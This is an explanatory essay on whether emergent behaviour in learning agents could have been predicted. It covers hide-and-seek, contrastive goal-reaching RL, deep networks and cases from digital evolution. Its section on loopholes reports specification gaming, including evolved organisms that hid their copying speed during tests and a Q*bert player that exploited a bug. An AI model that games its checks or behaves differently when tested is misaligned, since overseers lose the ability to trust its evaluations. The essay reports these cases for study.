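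With a curiosity reward, whether agents will handle the boxes is fairly easy to predict, because the designer largely decides it by choosing what to count. Baker and colleagues take this as an argument for competition, since nobody had to tell the hiders that boxes were important. The argument is reasonable, but they measured how far agents and boxes moved, which is a crude measure of useful behaviour. They had also steered their hide-and-seek agents in other ways, by supplying walls and enclosing the arena.

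### Whether the skills carried over

Hiders that build a fort appear to understand building. Baker and colleagues tested how much of this apparent understanding carried over outside the game. They took networks trained in hide-and-seek, reset their final layer and trained them on five new single-agent tasks. They compared the results with those of networks that started from random weights and networks first trained with a curiosity reward.

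| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both others |
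| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as untrained networks, but slightly slower to learn |

Shelter construction, in the last row, is the task most like building a fort, yet agents that had already trained on hundreds of millions of games learned it slightly more slowly than networks trained from scratch.

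Tests on agents taken from each of the six stages support the same conclusion. Performance on lock and return rose steadily with the stage, and agents from the sixth did 20 per cent better than agents from the first, so playing the game seems to have improved their memory for places. On the two building tasks, agents that had learned only to run and chase did about as well as agents that had gone on to build forts and lock ramps. Agents from the first stage were very good at counting objects, but later ones lost this ability.

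A striking behaviour in one game is therefore weak evidence of a general capability. Training only reinforces movements that led to reward in certain situations. A network can get that reward through habits that work for these boxes, walls and opponents, without learning anything about shelters that it could use elsewhere. Someone watching the game cannot tell the difference, because we assume that the agents understand shelters, as people who build forts usually do. Baker and colleagues suspect that their agents' skills are "entangled", meaning that training cannot easily reuse one without the rest.

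The tests may have put the agents at a slight disadvantage, because the new tasks had no opponents and the team filled the inputs that normally describe opponents with zeros. The skills carried over better within hide-and-seek. Hiders trained in teams of up to three still coped in teams of four to six, or with three or four ramps instead of two, and their scores fell only gradually. A forecaster could reasonably expect the behaviour to survive in a somewhat larger version of the same game, but should expect little from it in a different one.

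### A map of when agents coordinate

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) maps how settings affect behaviour in finer detail than the seven-row table, but for a much simpler world. Agents move on a square grid towards a single goal. Each receives 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.005 for every step. Yamaguchi used grids 8, 16, 24 and 32 squares wide and five densities, from one agent per 32 squares to one per two squares. He left out the largest and most crowded case because of the computation it required, and ran each of the other 19 combinations with 50 random seeds.

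Two numbers describe each combination. One is the share of test games in which every agent reaches the goal. The other is a stability index,

*S* = 1 − *v* / *v*ₘₐₓ

where *v* measures how widely the agents' errors in predicting their own reward vary during training, and *v*ₘₐₓ is the largest such value in the study. Low stability suggests that each agent's surroundings keep shifting because the others are still learning, an effect that Yamaguchi calls kernel drift.

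The resulting map has three regimes. On small, sparse grids, the agents learn to arrive together and keep doing so. On large or crowded grids, they jam, and almost no game ends with everyone at the goal. A fragile region lies between these two, where coordination forms, collapses and forms again. The number of agents alone does not determine the regime. Sixteen agents on the 16-wide grid coordinated reliably, while 18 agents on the 24-wide grid repeatedly lost and regained coordination.

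Yamaguchi then removed the label that normally tells each agent which one it is. Without the labels, the three regimes vanished and success was flat at every density. All the agents share a single network, which can learn to treat them differently only if they are labelled. Otherwise, agents in the same position do the same thing, like two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side. In this check, which covered only the two smaller grids with 25 seeds, whether coordination appeared at all depended on a detail that few people would list among the rules of the game.

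Yamaguchi set the line between high and low on each measure at the 60th percentile of the study's own results, so about eight of the 19 combinations count as high however well the agents do overall, and a different selection of grids would move the map's borders. The success measure also exaggerates the effect of crowding. If each agent had a 99 per cent chance of arriving, independently of the others, both agents in a pair would arrive in 98 per cent of games, but all 256 agents in a larger group would arrive in only about 8 per cent, even though no individual was worse at finding its way. This effect may account for some of the apparent collapse, although the cycles of collapse and recovery are harder to explain this way.

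Somebody planning to train the same kind of agents on a grid 20 squares wide could use the neighbouring cases on such a map to forecast whether the agents will coordinate, waver or jam. They could predict the score and, loosely, the kind of behaviour, but not which agent gives way to which or when a fragile group will next fall apart. The combination that Yamaguchi left out, 512 agents on the largest grid, would be a fair test of the map, since the cases around it all suggest a jam.

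The map cannot show a strategy that nobody has thought of. Agents on this grid can only move in four directions or stay put, so they have very few ways to behave unexpectedly. A map of hide-and-seek could just as easily use the number of boxes and the size of the arena as its axes, but it could not include a region for box surfing until somebody had discovered it. Yamaguchi's map also took 950 training runs to draw, so the method mostly replaces forecasting with trying things out.

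*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose a group's behaviour rather than predict it. In its test game, agents harvest apples that grow back more slowly when few are left, and can briefly knock one another out of play. The method compares whole games by a measure for the group, such as equality or peace, and trains a network to turn those comparisons into rewards for individual agents. Changing only the measure changed what the group did, and some groups learned to hold back when apples were scarce.

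This makes one aspect of the behaviour more predictable in the single game where Caftory and colleagues tested it, but leaves other aspects undetermined. For example, their measure of sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples, which would rise if agents harvested carefully or if they did nothing until shortly before the end.

### Hide-and-seek since 2025

The most direct return to the game came in October 2026 with *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra played both sides of a version with one hider and one seeker, who take turns. The agents see the arena as video images and act by writing short computer programs. Their networks do not change during play, but after each round of five games they write notes on what worked, which they read before the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (at most 20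 games), and seekers were using ramps to climb over walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). In 2019 the same milestones took about 25 million and 100 million games.

Chi and colleagues warn against reading this comparison as a ratio of learning speeds, although it looks spectacular and their abstract emphasises it. The agents of 2019 started with random parameters and had to discover that boxes block the view. A language model has already learned this in training, before its first game. Its training data very probably also included accounts of the original experiment, whose strategies newspapers and textbooks have described many times. The language-model agents' main difficulty was getting the movements right. In one game a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

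Such agents may be easier to predict in one respect. Asking what a sensible person would do with a ramp was already a good way to predict the early strategies in 2019, and it should work even better for a system trained on what people write. It is unclear whether this method would also predict exploits. The paper reports neither box surfing nor any new equivalent, but it describes a single recorded run that was far smaller than the original experiment.

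*A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) presents a fast simulator for search problems such as finding missing people. Its agents explore terrain and look for hidden targets. Despite the similar name, the paper does not revisit forts or ramps. The simulator matters to forecasting only because of its speed. With one agent making random moves, it simulates up to 33 million steps per second. At that rate, the 31.7 billion steps that the original agents needed to reach ramp defence would take about 16 minutes, though in a far simpler world and without any learning. Where simulation is that fast, researchers can run hundreds of variants and draw maps like Yamaguchi's.

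None of these projects trained new agents from scratch in the original arena, although OpenAI published the arena's code in 2019. It is therefore still unknown whether another team, using its own training software, would see the same six strategies. The trouble with small batches and a restricted critic suggests that such a team might well not get past the third or fourth strategy without copying OpenAI's settings closely.

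## Agents that learn to reach goals without a reward

Agents can also learn unplanned skills without competition. In contrastive reinforcement learning, an agent has no opponent or hand-written reward, only an example of the state it should reach, yet it learns to do things that nobody asked for. This surprised the researchers who first trained an agent this way on a single hard goal. Fourteen months later, some of them explained much of the surprising behaviour and used the explanation to change what the agent did. The method is therefore a better test than hide-and-seek of whether surprising behaviour could have been predicted.

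### How the method works

The agent records every attempt. Nearly all the early attempts fail, but each one still produces some result, and the record includes the steps that led to it. A failed attempt to put a block in a bin may be a good example of how to push a block against a wall, and the agent learns from these accidental results.

Two neural networks, called encoders, turn situations into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that work like positions on a map. The first encoder, φ (phi), gives a position to a state *s* combined with an action *a*. The second, ψ (psi), gives a position to a state *g* that might be a goal. The score of an action for a goal is the distance between the two positions, with a minus sign:

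*f*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = −‖φ(*s*, *a*) − ψ(*g*)‖

Training should place an action close to the states that tend to follow it. The program picks a moment from a stored attempt and a state from later in the same attempt, *g*₁. With a discount factor of 0.99, this state comes about 100 steps later on average. The program then adds randomly chosen states from other attempts, *g*₂ to *g*ₖ. As in a multiple-choice test, the encoders must pick out the state that really came later. Training minimises the InfoNCE loss:

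loss = −log [ exp *f*(*s*, *a*, *g*₁) / ( exp *f*(*s*, *a*, *g*₁) + exp *f*(*s*, *a*, *g*₂) + … + exp *f*(*s*, *a*, *g*ₖ) ) ]

The fraction is the true future state's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. Suppose a robot arm has just pushed a block to the left, and the program compares one true future state with two random ones.

| Candidate state | Distance from the action | exp(score) | Share |
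|---|---|---|---|
| Block against the left wall (true) | 1 | 0.368 | 66.5% |
| Block in the right-hand corner | 2 | 0.135 | 24.5% |
| Block under the raised arm | 3 | 0.050 | 9.0% |

The loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41. If training moves the true state to a distance of 0.5 and the others to 2.5 and 3.5, the true state's share rises to 84 per cent and the loss falls to 0.17. Before any training, all three distances would be about equal, each state's share would be about a third, and the loss would be about 1.10.

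The two encoders together serve as the critic, and a third network, the policy, learns to choose the actions with the highest score for a given goal. If the goal is at a distance of 1.2 from "push left" and 2.0 from "push right", the policy will tend to push left. Some versions replace the distance with an inner product, which is large when two embeddings point the same way. If the embeddings are of equal length, both measures rank the actions in the same order.

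### Skills before the first success

Earlier researchers using this method gave the agent goals of varying difficulty, so that easy ones would prepare it for hard ones. Liu and colleagues gave their agent only the hardest goal while it collected experience. Their tasks were a spiral maze and three jobs for a simulated robot arm: moving a block to a bin, putting a lid on a box and inserting a peg into a hole.

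Random movement solved none of the arm tasks in 600,000 attempts at each. The trained agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. By then it had learned, in the same order in all three tasks, to move its hand around, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick the object up and carry it. It also did things that didn't help, such as knocking the peg against the box and punching the lid so that it flipped over.

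Even someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have predicted the order of the skills, because an arm can't lift a block before it can reach it. But the experts' intuition was wrong about the much simpler question of whether the method would work at all. Liu and colleagues had not expected it to, since its scores for an unreached goal are guesses and nothing in it seemed to encourage exploration. It even did better than the same method with a set of goals that people had graded by difficulty, and better than a standard algorithm with a detailed reward for progress.

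To find out what drove the agent's exploration, Liu and colleagues replaced the two encoders with one network that takes in the state, action and goal together. The agent no longer explored effectively, which suggested that the embeddings were responsible, but the team could not explain how.

### Deeper networks

A layer is one stage of computation in a neural network. Networks for reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, and earlier studies had found that adding more helped little or made performance worse. Wang and colleagues tested contrastive reinforcement learning with 4 to 64 layers on ten tasks, and with up to 1,024 on a maze for a simulated humanoid. To train such deep networks, they used known techniques such as residual connections, which let each block of layers adjust its input instead of replacing it. Only the encoders reached 1,024 layers. The researchers kept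 the policy at 512 because its training had broken down at the greater depth.

An agent's score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spends near its goal. The "ant" in these tasks is a four-legged robot.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Steps gained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 454 | 2.5 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 172 | 1.8 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 380 | 7.3 |
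| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 275 | 25 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 636 | 52 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 156 | 50 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 59 | 1,051 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2 to 50 times. The largest ratios can mislead because they come from agents that could do almost nothing with 4 layers. Humanoid U-Maze improved 50-fold and Ant Hardest Maze less than twofold, yet the ant gained slightly more time at its goal than the humanoid did. Even after a thousandfold gain, the humanoid in Humanoid Big Maze is at its goal only 6 per cent of the time.

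The results often jump at a particular number of layers, which Wang and colleagues call the critical depth. It is 8 for Ant Big Maze and 64 for Humanoid U-Maze. Their networks grow in blocks of four layers, but they doubled the depth from one test to the next, so a jump reported at 16 layers might already have happened at 12.

The agents' behaviour also changes with network depth. On open ground, the humanoid starts to walk upright at 16 layers. In the U-Maze, a wall stands between it and the goal. With 64 layers, the humanoid struggles at the wall and collapses. With 256 layers, it folds forward and levers itself over, or sits on the wall and wriggles across. Wang and colleagues know of no earlier goal-reaching method that produced such behaviour in this humanoid.

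In this maze, the score jumps at the critical depth of 64 layers, but the vaulting appears in the 256-layer agent. Someone who had correctly predicted the critical depth would still not have known that the humanoid would vault.

### Whether small networks gave any warning

The score with 4 layers is a poor guide to the score with 64. The humanoid on open ground and the ant in the U4-Maze are almost level with 4 layers, at 12.6 and 11.4 steps, but with 64 layers the humanoid reaches 649 and the ant only 286.

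The size of the agent's observation looks like a more promising predictor, and a forecaster would know it before training. The observation contains 17 numbers for the arm in Arm Push Easy, 29 for the ant and 268 for the humanoid. Wang and colleagues point out that depth helped most where this number was largest. This is broadly true when improvement is measured as a ratio, although the ant improved 63-fold in one maze, more than the humanoid did on open ground. The pattern fails when improvement is measured in steps gained, because the humanoid had both the largest gain and the smallest.

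Some experiments on shallow networks would have been misleading about deeper ones. Training on larger batches of experience helped with 64 layers but made hardly any difference with 4, so a sensible researcher who tested only the 4-layer network would have stopped trying larger batches.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that separated gathering experience from learning from it. One agent, the collector, acted and stored its attempts, while a deep and a shallow network both learned from this store without acting. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did far better than the shallow one. When the collector had only 4 layers, both learners did badly. Deeper networks learn more from good experience, but a deep network is also needed to gather it. A forecaster who tried to save money by training a deep network on a small agent's records would therefore have seen no benefit and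 predicted no jump. When the team trained networks on ready-made datasets instead, performance dropped sharply in two out of three environments as depth rose from 4 to 64 layers.

A forecaster would have learned more from inspecting the small network than from measuring its score. In the U4-Maze, the ant has to start by moving away from its goal. Wang and colleagues mapped the values the critic assigned to each part of the maze. The 4-layer critic's values roughly tracked straight-line distance to the goal, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the route around the wall. From the 4-layer map, a forecaster could have seen that the critic's values ignored the wall and predicted that an agent which learned about the wall would go around it, but could not have predicted how many layers that would take.

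The paper describes no attempt to predict a critical depth from smaller networks, and nobody has shown that the jumps could not have been predicted. The score counts only time near the goal, which may make gradual progress look abrupt. Wang and colleagues do forecast that performance will keep improving beyond 1,024 layers, especially on the hardest tasks. Testing this would take a long time, since training in the U-Maze took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

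### Several agents and one goal

By 2025 single-goal training had a precedent, and a forecaster could ask whether it would also work for a team. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small battles modelled on the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield. All the agents use the same network and share a single goal, which is to bring the total health of the enemy units to zero.

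The team compared its method with two versions of PPO, the algorithm that trained the hide-and-seek agents. In IPPO, each agent learns independently, while MAPPO adds centralised training. Both received a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. The table gives each method's best average win rate during training.

| Battle | Contrastive method | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 94% | 36% | 0% |
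| 8 marines against 8 | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two methods designed for rare rewards did no better in the battle with stalkers and zealots on both sides, where MASER won 1 per cent of its games and LAGMA won none. MAPPO with random noise added to its actions or network also won none.

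The zeros make the other methods look worse than they are, because researchers normally train them with extra reward for damaging enemies, which Nimonkar and colleagues deliberately left out. In battles with random starting positions and unit types, MAPPO learned more slowly than the contrastive method but ended up with a better policy when teams had five agents. With ten agents, the contrastive method won more often.

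As with the robot arm, tactics developed before the first win. In the battle with stalkers and zealots, the agents first ran away until they hit the edge of the map and died. Later they stood still and shot at the approaching enemy. After about 4 million steps they used two tactics familiar to StarCraft players: kiting, in which a unit alternates between shooting and retreating, and concentrating fire on one enemy. By 8 million steps, stalkers and zealots fought differently from each other, although they shared a network.

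Anyone who knew the game could have listed these tactics in advance, but it was harder to predict that the agents would find them without ever having won. Nimonkar and colleagues write that it was intuitively unclear whether the method should work over such long tasks. Liu and colleagues' result was the best available reason to expect success, and a forecast based on it would have been right.

### Where the exploration comes from

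*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) answered the question that the single-goal study left open. Its answer is the best argument against calling this behaviour unpredictable, because it starts from the training objective and leads to testable predictions.

The first part of the argument shows that the agent has a reward after all. Bastankhah and colleagues use the inner-product version of the score and assume that training works as intended, so that the embedding of an action is the average embedding of the states that follow it, with sooner states counting for more. The score of an action for the goal is then

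φ(*s*, *a*) · ψ(*g*) = (1 − γ) × expected value of ( *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ), where *r*ₜ = ψ(*s*ₜ) · ψ(*g*)

The sum in brackets is an ordinary reinforcement learning return, where the reward at each step is the similarity between the embeddings of the current state and the goal. Nobody wrote this reward, but a policy that maximises the score also maximises the reward. The agent heads for states that resemble the goal in its own embeddings, however wrong those embeddings are.

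The second part explains why the agent doesn't get stuck in the first such place. Before training, all states have nearly the same embedding, so they all look like the goal. The InfoNCE loss rewards differences between states, and a component that all states share doesn't help tell them apart. It also leaves less room for differences, because each embedding has a length of 1. If the component in the direction of the goal is 0.9, it takes up 0.81 of the squared length and leaves only 0.19. Training therefore shrinks the shared component in the states that the agent has visited. These states become less similar to the goal, which makes the unvisited ones more attractive by comparison. Once the agent finds the goal, training has the opposite effect on the states along the successful path. The goal is now a true future state for each of them, so training makes them more similar to it, and the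 agent follows that path again.

This resolves both objections that had led Liu and colleagues to expect failure. The estimates for an unreached goal are wrong, but the error is useful because they are too optimistic about places the agent hasn't seen. Exploration comes from the critic's loss. The effect resembles that of a curiosity reward, except that no designer adds or tunes it.

Bastankhah and colleagues then checked whether the effect needs a neural network. They replaced the networks with a table that stores 16 numbers for each state, and tested the agent on a small maze and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs on three pegs. The agent still explored well. Before it found the goal, the states it visited most were the least similar to the goal, and afterwards they were the most similar. When the table held a separate similarity value for every pair of states, the agent needed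 about 100 times as much experience and rarely succeeded.

The useful part is the low-rank representation, which describes many relationships with few numbers. The Tower of Hanoi with five discs has 243 positions and so 59,049 ordered pairs of positions, each of which the agent has to learn separately if it uses a full table. Embeddings with sixteen numbers per position take only 3,888 numbers in total, and changing one position's embedding alters its similarity to all the others at once.

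### Changing the behaviour on purpose

An explanation of a known result can be tailored to fit it, so Bastankhah and colleagues tested theirs by interfering with the agent. In a maze with four rooms, they gave a patch of floor in one room the same embedding as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often, and even on its way to the real goal it often detoured to the patch. When they moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal, it went to the nearest area whose embedding resembled the goal's, even if a shorter path led directly to the goal.

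Bastankhah and colleagues also gave all the states in one room the opposite of the goal's embedding. The agent avoided the room both during and after training and found other routes. The researchers suggest that designers could use this to keep agents away from dangerous places.

The unaltered agent did not avoid that room, so this was a real forecast of a kind of strategy. It also suggests that the original surprise was avoidable. Treating unvisited places as promising until proven otherwise is an old principle, and R-MAX, an algorithm from 2002, explores in much the same way. In 2024, a patient theorist could have worked out from the loss that contrastive training has this effect, but apparently nobody did so before the experiment showed it.

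The theory still can't predict much of the agent's behaviour in advance. To predict where the agent will go next, a forecaster needs its current embeddings, which exist only once training is under way. From the task description alone, a forecaster can predict that the agent will leave places where it hasn't found the goal, but not the order in which it will visit the rest. In the robot-arm task, Bastankhah and colleagues saw the hand move towards areas that resembled the goal, which then lost their resemblance, as the theory predicts, but this pattern isn't enough to predict whether the arm will flick the block or lift it.

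The proof also relies on idealised conditions, including a fixed embedding for the goal and a symmetrical starting point. The authors acknowledge that these conditions often fail in practice, although the trend persisted in their experiments. Given an unreachable goal, the table-based agent eventually explored its whole maze. This seems to conflict with the earlier result from Liu and colleagues, whose neural-network agent got stuck in a different maze and left much of it unexplored when its goal was impossible. The simple model may therefore be missing something about the neural-network agent. The study also provides little evidence about critical depth, since its neural networks had only two hidden layers.

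### Depth without the contrastive method

Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from deepening the networks of other algorithms. Three standard methods that learn from rewards did not improve beyond 4 layers. Two methods that learn by imitating the agent's own earlier actions failed on the humanoid and Ant Big Maze tasks at every depth, although one improved with depth on an easy arm task. On this evidence, a forecaster would have expected depth to help contrastive reinforcement learning but few other methods.

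Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, found another method that benefits. They describe the earlier gains as specific to contrastive learning, and replace its critic with one based on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here, "survival" means that the agent has not yet reached its goal. The critic estimates the chance of reaching the goal at each step, given that the agent hasn't reached it before. If that chance is 20 per cent at each of three steps, the probability of still not being there afterwards is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The value of an action is

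value = −( *S*₀ + γ*S*₁ + γ²*S*₂ + … )

where *S*ₜ is the probability that the agent has still not reached the goal at step *t*. An attempt that ends without success is also useful, because it shows that reaching the goal would have taken longer than the attempt lasted.

This formula penalises each step before arrival and ignores everything after it, so the best policy is to reach the goal as fast as possible. The humanoid lunged at its target at full speed and fell over on arrival, and the robot arm hit a cube so hard that the cube shot past the target. With a 32-layer network, the humanoid reached its goal in every test but spent almost no time there.

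This lunging was the most predictable behaviour in any of these studies. Control engineers have known since the 1950s that minimising travel time tends to produce full force in one direction or the other, which they call bang-bang control. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues use this theory to explain the lunging. To fix it, they counted the agent as having arrived only after it matched the goal for several steps in a row, 32 for the humanoid. The humanoid then slowed down as it approached and, with a 32-layer network, stayed at the target for almost 600 of the 1,000 steps.

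A forecaster could not have told from a video of either lunging humanoid whether more layers would help. Wang and colleagues' 4-layer humanoid threw itself at its target, and a deeper network corrected this. In the survival method without the change, the objective caused the lunging, so a deeper network only made the humanoid better at it.

The new method with 32 layers clearly beat the contrastive method with up to 64 layers in 7 of 12 environments, particularly in the ant mazes. In a maze enlarged to four times its original dimensions, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, while the contrastive method succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time. The new method did worse on Arm Push Hard, where the arm rarely touched the cube by chance and so had little to learn from. Most of the contrastive results in the comparison came from Wang and colleagues, so they are not an independent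 replication of the original gains.

Results with the new method also show that critical depth depends on the algorithm as well as the task. On Arm Push Easy, the contrastive method needed 16 layers to do about as well as the survival method did with 4. Critical depths measured for one algorithm would therefore be of little use for predicting another's.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues suggest a more general rule, that learning by classification may be what allows deeper networks to help. Both successful critics learn this way, by choosing among possible answers, whereas many older critics learn by estimating a number directly. If the rule held, forecasters could check for classification before training. But goal-conditioned supervised learning, one of the two imitation methods that Wang and colleagues tested, gained little from depth, although the new paper lists it as a classification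 method.

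## Unplanned strategies in simulated evolution, games and pricing

Long before hide-and-seek, researchers were telling stories about programs that found solutions they hadn't expected. Many of the best come from digital evolution, which breeds programs instead of training them. These stories show that a surprise happened, and often how, but not how often to expect one. Estimating that requires running the same experiment many times and counting every result. Economists have done this with programs that learn to set prices, and had discussed beforehand what such programs might do.

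### Creatures that fell over

Digital evolution starts with a population of random designs. A formula called the fitness function scores each design, and the program copies the best ones with small random changes, repeating the cycle for many generations. The fitness function has the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning and can have the same gaps.

In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred populations of several hundred simulated creatures, built from blocks, for tasks such as swimming, walking, jumping or competing for a green cube. He scored walking by a creature's average ground speed over a ten-second life. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of similar cases, describes how he hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but the early creatures evolved to be tall and stiff, and fell over. Some added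 a somersault to travel further.

Simple arithmetic would have been enough to predict this. When a rigid tower 20 metres tall topples, its centre moves about 10 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average of 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. The formula gave no extra credit for using legs. The remedy was to let each creature collapse before timing began.

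Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. His first formula measured the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures grew into towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that had started closest to the ground rose. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, from creatures with a few large blocks for a head on top of a long thin pole. They toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. Krcah had not anticipated this, even though he had just seen creatures score by being tall. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have closed the loophole, because the head ends up near the ground.

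### Loopholes in the rules, the code and the hardware

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University studied how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. To keep them from evolving to copy faster, he had his system test each mutant on its own and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stopped rising for a while, as he expected, but then rose again because the test always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

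Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the organisms' normal surroundings. Some tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform these only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and those that passed went on to copy themselves faster. This second loophole was easier to foresee than the first, since a single test will miss some cases of a behaviour that varies at random.

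Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. One combination required the robot to walk without any foot touching the ground, which they had thought impossible because they assumed that it had to walk on its feet. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This loophole was visible in advance, because the simulator measured contact only at the feet. It also excluded the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over.

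In other cases the loophole is a bug in the code, so people can't predict it from the rules as they understand them. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert that found a way to complete the first level without the game advancing. Instead, the platforms blink and points accumulate. The player scored nearly a million points, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. Even the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know of the bug after decades of play.

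Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. When he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse. Nobody could have found this solution by studying the chip's design, because it depended on facts that were not in the design.

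| Case | What the researchers expected | What evolved | Where the loophole was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking creatures | Limbs or snake-like movement | Tall bodies that fell over | In the scoring formula |
| Self-copying organisms | Copying speed would stop rising | Organisms that hid their speed during tests | In the design of the test |
| Six-legged robot | No way to walk without using the feet | Walking on its elbows | In what the simulator counted |
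| Q\*bert | Ordinary play | Endless points on the first level | In the game's code |
| Chip | A working circuit | A working circuit that used stray electromagnetic effects | In one physical chip |

A careful reader had a fair chance of finding the loopholes listed in the first three rows. A tester might have found the Q\*bert bug, but only by trying long sequences of moves, which is roughly what the evolving player did.

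Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's light-seeking robots suggest a forecasting method that needs less ingenuity. The robots had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the strengths of the connections between them. The textbook solution is to steer gently towards the light, but many robots reached it by spinning in loops, and some reversed into it. Watson and Ficici found that this was because a very large share of all possible settings makes a robot spin, while only a tiny share provides the delicate balance that the textbook solution needs. A forecaster could have drawn a few thousand settings at random before evolution began, simulated each one, and predicted whatever kind of behaviour was common. This would have pointed to spinning, but it would not work for a strategy as rare as the Q\*bert sequence.

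Precedent also helps predict these strategies. Sims published outtakes of his creatures cheating in unexpected ways, and his early swimmers had gained speed by twitching small body parts very fast, which exploited errors that built up as the simulator approximated movement step by step. Later, Nick Cheney and colleagues bred soft robots in a simulator that took coarser time steps for smaller bodies. The robots shrank to a few cells, sank slightly into the floor between steps, and were carried along by the force the simulator used to push them back out. Someone who knew about the swimmers could have expected the soft robots to find some source of free energy, though not this one. The hide-and-seek agents that pushed ramps through walls also exploited flaws in simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues write that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do,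 which would make the surprises at least partly predictable, although even these researchers still get comical results in a new simulator.

### Wrestlers and flag-carriers

Many unplanned strategies in contests between learning agents don't depend on a loophole. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in four games. In the sumo game, an agent won by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. The winner gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. In a draw, both lost 1,000.

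Random movements almost never win a fight, so the team added a reward at every step for basics such as standing up, then gradually removed it over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. After that, the humanoids developed a stable fighting stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In another run, one agent charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. In a blocking game, the blocker raised its hand and the runner learned to duck under it. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker feinted left and right before shooting.

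Bansal and colleagues don't say what they expected. A wrestling coach could have listed most of these moves in advance, because they work for simulated bodies for the same reasons as for real ones. Different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour, so the coach could not have predicted which run would produce which move.

Agents that kept the step-by-step reward throughout training were easier to predict. In sumo, this reward encouraged staying upright and penalised distance from the centre of the ring. These agents learned to stand up and move to the centre, and they lost by a clear margin to agents whose step-by-step reward had been phased out.

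The team was surprised by which training opponents worked best. Agents that trained only against the latest version of their opponent did worst. Ants did best when their opponents were drawn at random from the whole of training, winning 50 per cent of their matches against agents trained in other ways, compared with 34 per cent for ants that had faced only the latest version. Humanoids did best when their opponents came from the more recent half of training, winning 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those that had faced only the latest version. A forecaster with only the ant results would therefore have picked the wrong opponents for the humanoids. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the results differ because an untrained ant is still an obstacle in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over by itself.

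Some of the wrestlers' skills transferred to another task. In a simulated wind they had never encountered, they stayed upright for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the figures were 123 and 95. The wrestlers' skills transferred better than those of the hide-and-seek agents, probably because staying upright in wind is nearly the same task as staying upright when shoved.

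*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) reports a larger experiment with the video game Quake III Arena. In its Capture the Flag mode, two teams try to carry off each other's flag. The agents received only the pixels on the screen and the game's points, yet they won more often than strong human players. They learned to find their way around, follow others and defend. People had played the game for years, so a forecaster could have predicted these behaviours from how they played.

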